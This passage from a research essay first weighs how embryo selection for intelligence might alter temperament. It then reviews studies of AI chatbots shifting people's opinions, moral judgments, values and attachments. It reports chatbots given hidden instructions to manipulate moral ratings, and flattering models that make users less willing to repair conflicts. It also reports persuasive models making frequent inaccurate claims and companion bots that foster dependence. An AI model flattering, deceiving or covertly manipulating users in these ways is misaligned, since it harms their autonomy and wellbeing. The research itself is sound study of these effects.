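Researchers have published some of the genetic correlations needed to predict how selecting for intelligence would affect motivation. Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, asked 134,935 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The genetic correlation between impatience and intelligence was −0.39, so variants linked to higher intelligence also tend to be linked to patience.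 *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* reports correlations of −0.19 between general cognitive ability and negative emotion, and −0.06 between cognitive ability and positive emotion, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The table shows the formula applied to these results. The calculations use assumed heritabilities of 0.4 for the emotions and 0.5 for impatience, since twin-study estimates for impatience range from 0.35 to 0.62.

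| Trait | Genetic correlation with cognition | Shift from 5 IQ points | Shift from 50 IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | −0.39 | −0.12 | −1.2 |
| Negative emotion | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Positive emotion | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.2 |

The shifts from a 5-point gain are tiny. A randomly chosen child with the gain would be more patient than one without it about 53% of the time. With a 50-point gain this rises to about 80%, a noticeable difference. Many would welcome it, because patient people are more likely to act on long-term goals. But in the same study, the genetic variants associated with patience were also associated, more weakly, with anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

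The inputs to this prediction are uncertain. Thorpe and colleagues estimate the genetic correlation between impatience and education at −0.57, but an earlier study with about a sixth as many people found −0.93. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) attributes to the environment 10–65% of what genetic scores seem to predict about school achievement. Heritability estimates may also be too high. In Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*, genetic epidemiologist Michel Nivard says that twins may rate their personalities as similar for reasons other than genes. If a trait's heritability were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the predicted shift would be half as large.

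### Why the formula fails for very large gains

Applying the formula to a gain of 200 points is a more serious problem than any of these uncertainties. Both r and h² describe differences among living people, nearly all of whom are within three genetic standard deviations of the average. A 200-point gain is a shift of 17 genetic standard deviations, and using the formula that far outside the range means assuming that every further step has the same effect as the first.

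*Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) notes that the effect of one variant may depend on other variants or on the environment. Such interactions are hard to detect now, when people have ordinary mixtures of variants, but they could become important in someone with nearly all the variants that raise intelligence. Selection also changes genetic correlations as some variants become universal, so animal breeders measure the correlations again instead of relying on them for many generations.

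A genetic correlation is also an average over the whole genome, and particular regions can show the opposite relationship. Thorpe and colleagues found that variants for impatience were associated with more rule-breaking and impulsive behaviour across the genome, but with less in one region of chromosome 6. The effect of a large enhancement would therefore depend on which variants an engineer chose.

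The effects of genetic selection would also depend on which abilities it targeted. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* separates fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, which draws on what they have learned. Variants specific to fluid ability tend to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and those specific to crystallized ability with a slightly higher risk. Selecting for interests could change personality more. In *Genetic associations with educational fields*, variants that go with studying technical subjects rather than social ones had a genetic correlation of −0.37 with agreeableness. If agreeableness has a heritability of 0.4, a government that used selection to move future engineers one genetic standard deviation toward technical subjects would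 make them about 0.23 standard deviations less agreeable.

The formula describes what happens when nobody tries to prevent the side effect. Breeders can instead select for one trait while holding another constant. If they knew the effect of every variant, their gain would be √(1 − r²) times as large as before, so they would keep 98% of it with r at 0.2 and 92% with r at 0.39. A careful programme could therefore avoid a known side effect with little loss, but it couldn't protect a value that nobody had thought to measure, such as love for one's children, for which there is no polygenic score.

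### Choosing temperament directly

Parents could change a child's temperament more by selecting for temperament than by selecting for IQ. Genes account for an estimated 30–60% of the variation in personality in twin studies, but Schwaba and colleagues stress that thousands of variants contribute, each with a tiny effect. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) pooled data from 611,037 to 1.14 million people and found that common variants explain 4.8–9.3% of the differences in measures of the five main personality traits. Family background accounted for little of this.

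The embryo selection formula predicts that choosing the best of ten embryos would move a trait by 0.24 to 0.33 standard deviations if the score captured all of that variation, though scores available now would move it less. That 0.24 to 0.33 shift is about five times the side effect of a 5-point IQ gain in the worked example. The Siberian foxes probably moved about twice as far per generation, mainly because Belyaev and Trut could observe each grown animal before deciding whether to breed from it.

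The biologist and philosopher Aleksandra Kornienko argues in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* (2025) that editing embryos is very unlikely to change human nature. She follows the philosopher Norman Daniels in setting three conditions for such a change: it must affect a trait that people consider important, be large, and spread through most of the population. She thinks the last condition would not be met, because most people will keep conceiving naturally and the rest will want different traits. Some parents might want a child pushy enough for Wall Street, and others an especially kind one. She thinks only a totalitarian government could make everyone choose the same traits.

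A rough calculation supports her view for modest selection. If a tenth of all children gained 5 IQ points, and this moved some trait by 0.05 standard deviations in each of them, the population's average would move by 0.005 standard deviations. Varied choices still would not cancel out every side effect, because parents who disagreed about kindness might agree about intelligence, and any trait that came with it would then shift in the same direction in all their children. Kornienko's conditions also concern the whole population, but a small enhanced group could matter a great deal if it held most of the power.

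Drugs could meet her conditions more easily than embryo editing could. Millions of adults already take GLP-1 drugs, which weaken hunger in most of them, and nobody had to control reproduction or wait for a generation to grow up. If a drug weakened anger or the wish for status, it could spread as fast as people chose to take it. They could also stop taking it, an option that someone edited as an embryo wouldn't have.

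## What AI systems already do to people's values

Far more people talk to chatbots than have ever taken a drug for Parkinson's disease or had electrodes put in their brains. According to CTV News, OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, after reaching 900 million weekly users in late February. A third of the 2,028 British adults surveyed for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

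A chatbot might change someone's opinion on one issue, the values they use to judge many issues, or the drives that underlie those values. Changes in opinion are the easiest to measure, so researchers know the most about them.

### How far chatbots shift opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them of a particular position. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' agreement with that position was on average 9.4 points higher than a control group's.

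The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals did. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Training after the initial stage also mattered a great deal, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, while training a model with ten times the computing power predicted a gain of only 1.6 points.

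Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to the persuasive effect of the models of 2025, though Dearnaley expects a superintelligence to persuade people largely in this way. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled humans in a series of experiments. AI out-persuaded a group of elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI also raised more than three times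 as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

Most of the effect wore off. When 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months later, the effect of talking with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking with a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If 40% survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰), but the later study still found about 15%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a conversation has a large temporary effect and a small lasting one. Kiley and Vaisey found something similar in ordinary life, where most changes in adults' survey answers were temporary.

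Small lasting effects could add up. Ten conversations that each produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points in the same direction would move someone by 19 points, if later conversations worked as well as the first. Shifts in different directions would largely cancel out. Outside paid experiments, few people may want to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a machine meant to change their minds.

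These results are weak evidence that people's values changed, because people can change an opinion without changing what they care about. A father who hears new evidence about sugar and tooth decay might start to support a tax on soft drinks and still care about his children's health as much as before. Since information was what persuaded people, many of the changes were probably of this kind.

### Moral advice and general values

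Moral judgments are closer to values than opinions about policy are. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above five and for strictness when it was below five.

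Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strictness cases, which 26 people had, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the cases discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the manipulation.

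However, the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to go anyway. Someone who happens to give an unusually harsh rating will probably give a milder one next time. The comparison cases started near the middle on average, so they don't fully control for this, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. The experiment also didn't test whether participants changed their judgment of similar cases they had never discussed, as they should have if their moral values had changed.

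Ordinary chatbots tend to flatter their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who consulted a flattering model about a conflict became less willing to repair it. They also trusted that model more than a less flattering one and were more likely to say they would use it again. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that people rarely adopt moral advice that an AI justifies badly, although they report following AI advice on health, careers and relationships.

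*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is the most direct test of general values, and it used Schwartz's questionnaire. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or favouring any value. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

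Compared with reading, the conversations moved people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of this came from higher scores for self-enhancement values such as power and achievement, while people's concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had disappeared. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking might explain part of the shift.

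A temporary shift could still matter if people consult a chatbot whenever they face a hard decision. They would make each decision while the shift lasted and might act like people with different values, even if a later questionnaire showed no change in their values. All three companies' models moved people in much the same direction, so using several chatbots wouldn't necessarily cancel the effect.

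Longer-lasting changes in values seem possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, that still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Nobody has shown that ordinary conversations with a chatbot can do the same.

### Companions and the wish for company

AI companions might affect people more deeply, because they appeal to the drive for attachment. Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 participants to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the AI, which they had created by adjusting the model's internal signals. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking.

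At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, slightly faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with addiction. Four weeks with a warm version did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health.

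This only partly resembles the compulsive gambling that some Parkinson's patients develop on dopamine drugs. Those drugs act directly on the brain's reward system, whereas these participants probably had an ordinary wish for company and directed it at something new. Higher doses of a drug also tend to cause stronger dependence, while the warmest version of the AI put people off. The experiment therefore shows that AI can give an existing drive a new object, but not that it can change the drive itself.

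The same experiment changed people's beliefs about AI consciousness, which may matter more for values. After a month, people who used a warm version rated the likelihood that AI is really conscious about 5 points higher than people who used a cold version. If enough people decided that AI systems could suffer, they might extend rules against cruelty to software without acquiring a new value. The abolition of slavery shows how much a society can change when people apply old moral rules to a group they had excluded.

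Talking to an AI also makes people more likely to choose one later. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a recent emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to the stranger. In a separate 28-day trial with 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

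The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the service intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those who were most involved with chatbots at the end spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. These links were weak. A user who was one standard deviation more involved spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with others. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the end, so some users may have turned to chatbots because they had already lost touch with their friends.

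If chatbots do replace time with friends, people's values might change indirectly, because people learn many of their values from one another. For example, someone who brings fewer problems to friends has fewer chances to hear that they are being selfish.

### Whether people are becoming more alike

AI would change society's values more if it moved everyone in the same direction than if it moved each person differently. Models give different people very similar answers. Rahman and colleagues compared the replies that one model gave to different participants about the same dilemma and found an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same content. The similarity between the participants' own messages was only 0.49 to 0.56.

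The first research on this question looked at AI-assisted writing. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a language model that favoured one side of a debate. The participants' texts leaned towards the model's side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards. Those models are long out of date, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) treats both effects as a problem for current assistants.

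An assistant without a deliberate slant can also make people's writing less varied. According to *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), AI help may improve each person's essay while making different people's essays more alike in their claims, examples and phrasing. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which AI help pulled non-Western users' writing towards Western conventions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of these experiments left a human in charge of the text. They may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when AI does most of the writing and a person steps in only at certain stages.

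More similar writing doesn't necessarily mean more similar views. Rahman and colleagues found that participants who had discussed a dilemma with a chatbot reused some of its words and ideas in their advice, but detected no convergence in the advice or in how people ranked their values. Writing can also become more divided. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that posts on one platform became more politically polarised after ChatGPT's launch. The paper interprets this as a change in what people posted, which may not reflect a change in what they believed.

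### The loop between models and their users

Developers keep training new models on people's writing, which increasingly reflects the output of earlier models. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis is based on this feedback loop. If models never changed, the similarity of their answers would have a limited effect.

In this mathematical model, every round trip between the users and the AI multiplies the weight of an old belief by the product of the number of users, the AI's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the AI. When this product is 0.9, an old belief keeps only about 0.5% of its weight after 50 round trips, so new observations can correct it. When the product is 1.1, the weight grows to about 117 times its original size over the same number of round trips, and a chance error in the first few observations can outweigh everything people learn later. The model assumes that users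 never talk to one another. It also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which makes it easier to apply to facts than to values.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the users. Each copy started with an opinion on a controversial question, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority, which summarised the group's opinions and advised everyone. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme. This is fairly weak evidence about people, because a language model told to trust an authority may adopt its view more easily than a person would.

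The evidence from real users comes from conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers extracted more than five million concepts from these conversations, arranged them in a tree with broad subjects at the top, and kept the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing both members of each pair held 1,000 concepts, 1 if every pair were unrelated, and 0 if all the concepts were identical.

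They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new model version replaced an old one, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could test. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users held many other factors constant. All six measures of diversity declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

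The researchers don't know what caused the drops, and they want randomised trials to find out. Their measure also reflects which subjects users raised, regardless of their opinions. If thousands of students asked about the same election for an essay, diversity would fall even if no two students agreed. The data are consistent with a loop that narrows people's beliefs, but are far from showing that values have become locked in. Dearnaley's feedback argument requires far more, because it depends on people being able to edit their drives.

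### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slower process that affects culture as a whole. Until recently, every story, custom and moral argument needed people to create, repeat and care about it. This gave culture some tendency to suit human beings, because a culture that badly harmed its members could lose the people who carried it on. If AI systems create, select and pass on much of what people read and hear, ideas could spread for other reasons, such as because they keep users online. Human values could then lose influence over culture without anyone arguing against them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any single breakthrough in AI.

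Companion chatbots are a small example of how this might work. If a company keeps whichever version users return to most, it may select one that people want more but like less. But participants in Kirk and colleagues' study also gradually lost interest in the warm versions and came to like the cold ones better. People still judge what AI offers them, and as long as companies need customers, those judgments influence which products survive.

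*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while human influence steadily declines. A financial crisis or a public backlash could slow either process. This is a good argument against inevitability, but it is less convincing for culture than for the economy. Current models can already write much of what people read, and the share they write could keep growing through wider use even if the models stopped improving.

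### What study would show a lasting change in values

Researchers could randomly assign people to use different chatbots for a year, preferably ones that differ in how much they flatter users or emphasise personal success. They would measure general values with Schwartz's questionnaire before the year, at its end and a year later. Kiley and Vaisey's test could then separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Participants should also judge dilemmas they had never discussed with an AI, and make choices that require them to give up money or time.

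Such a study would have to be large. If a chatbot shifted values by 0.45 standard deviations at first, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and 15% of that shift remained, as with political opinions, the lasting effect would be about 0.07 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group at the end. If only 37% of participants returned, as in the Character.AI survey, they would need to start with about 8,600 in each. Two groups of that size would still be less than a quarter of the sample in the 2025 persuasion experiments.

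Detecting a change in drives would be harder. Researchers would have to show that people's need for company, status or safety had become stronger or weaker, and that the change lasted long after they lost access to the chatbot. Showing that people want to talk to an AI more wouldn't be enough, because they may only have found a new way to satisfy the same need.

Even a very large trial could miss changes that AI causes across a whole society. People in every group would read the same news, watch the same films and talk to friends who use chatbots, so any change AI made to the culture would affect them all and wouldn't appear as a difference between groups. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing schools or towns that adopted AI at different times.

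Researchers should also follow teenagers, whose values are less settled than adults'. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. A trial with adults might find almost no lasting change while the next generation grew up with noticeably different values. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow teenagers into their twenties, and by then the chatbots they had grown up with would be obsolete.
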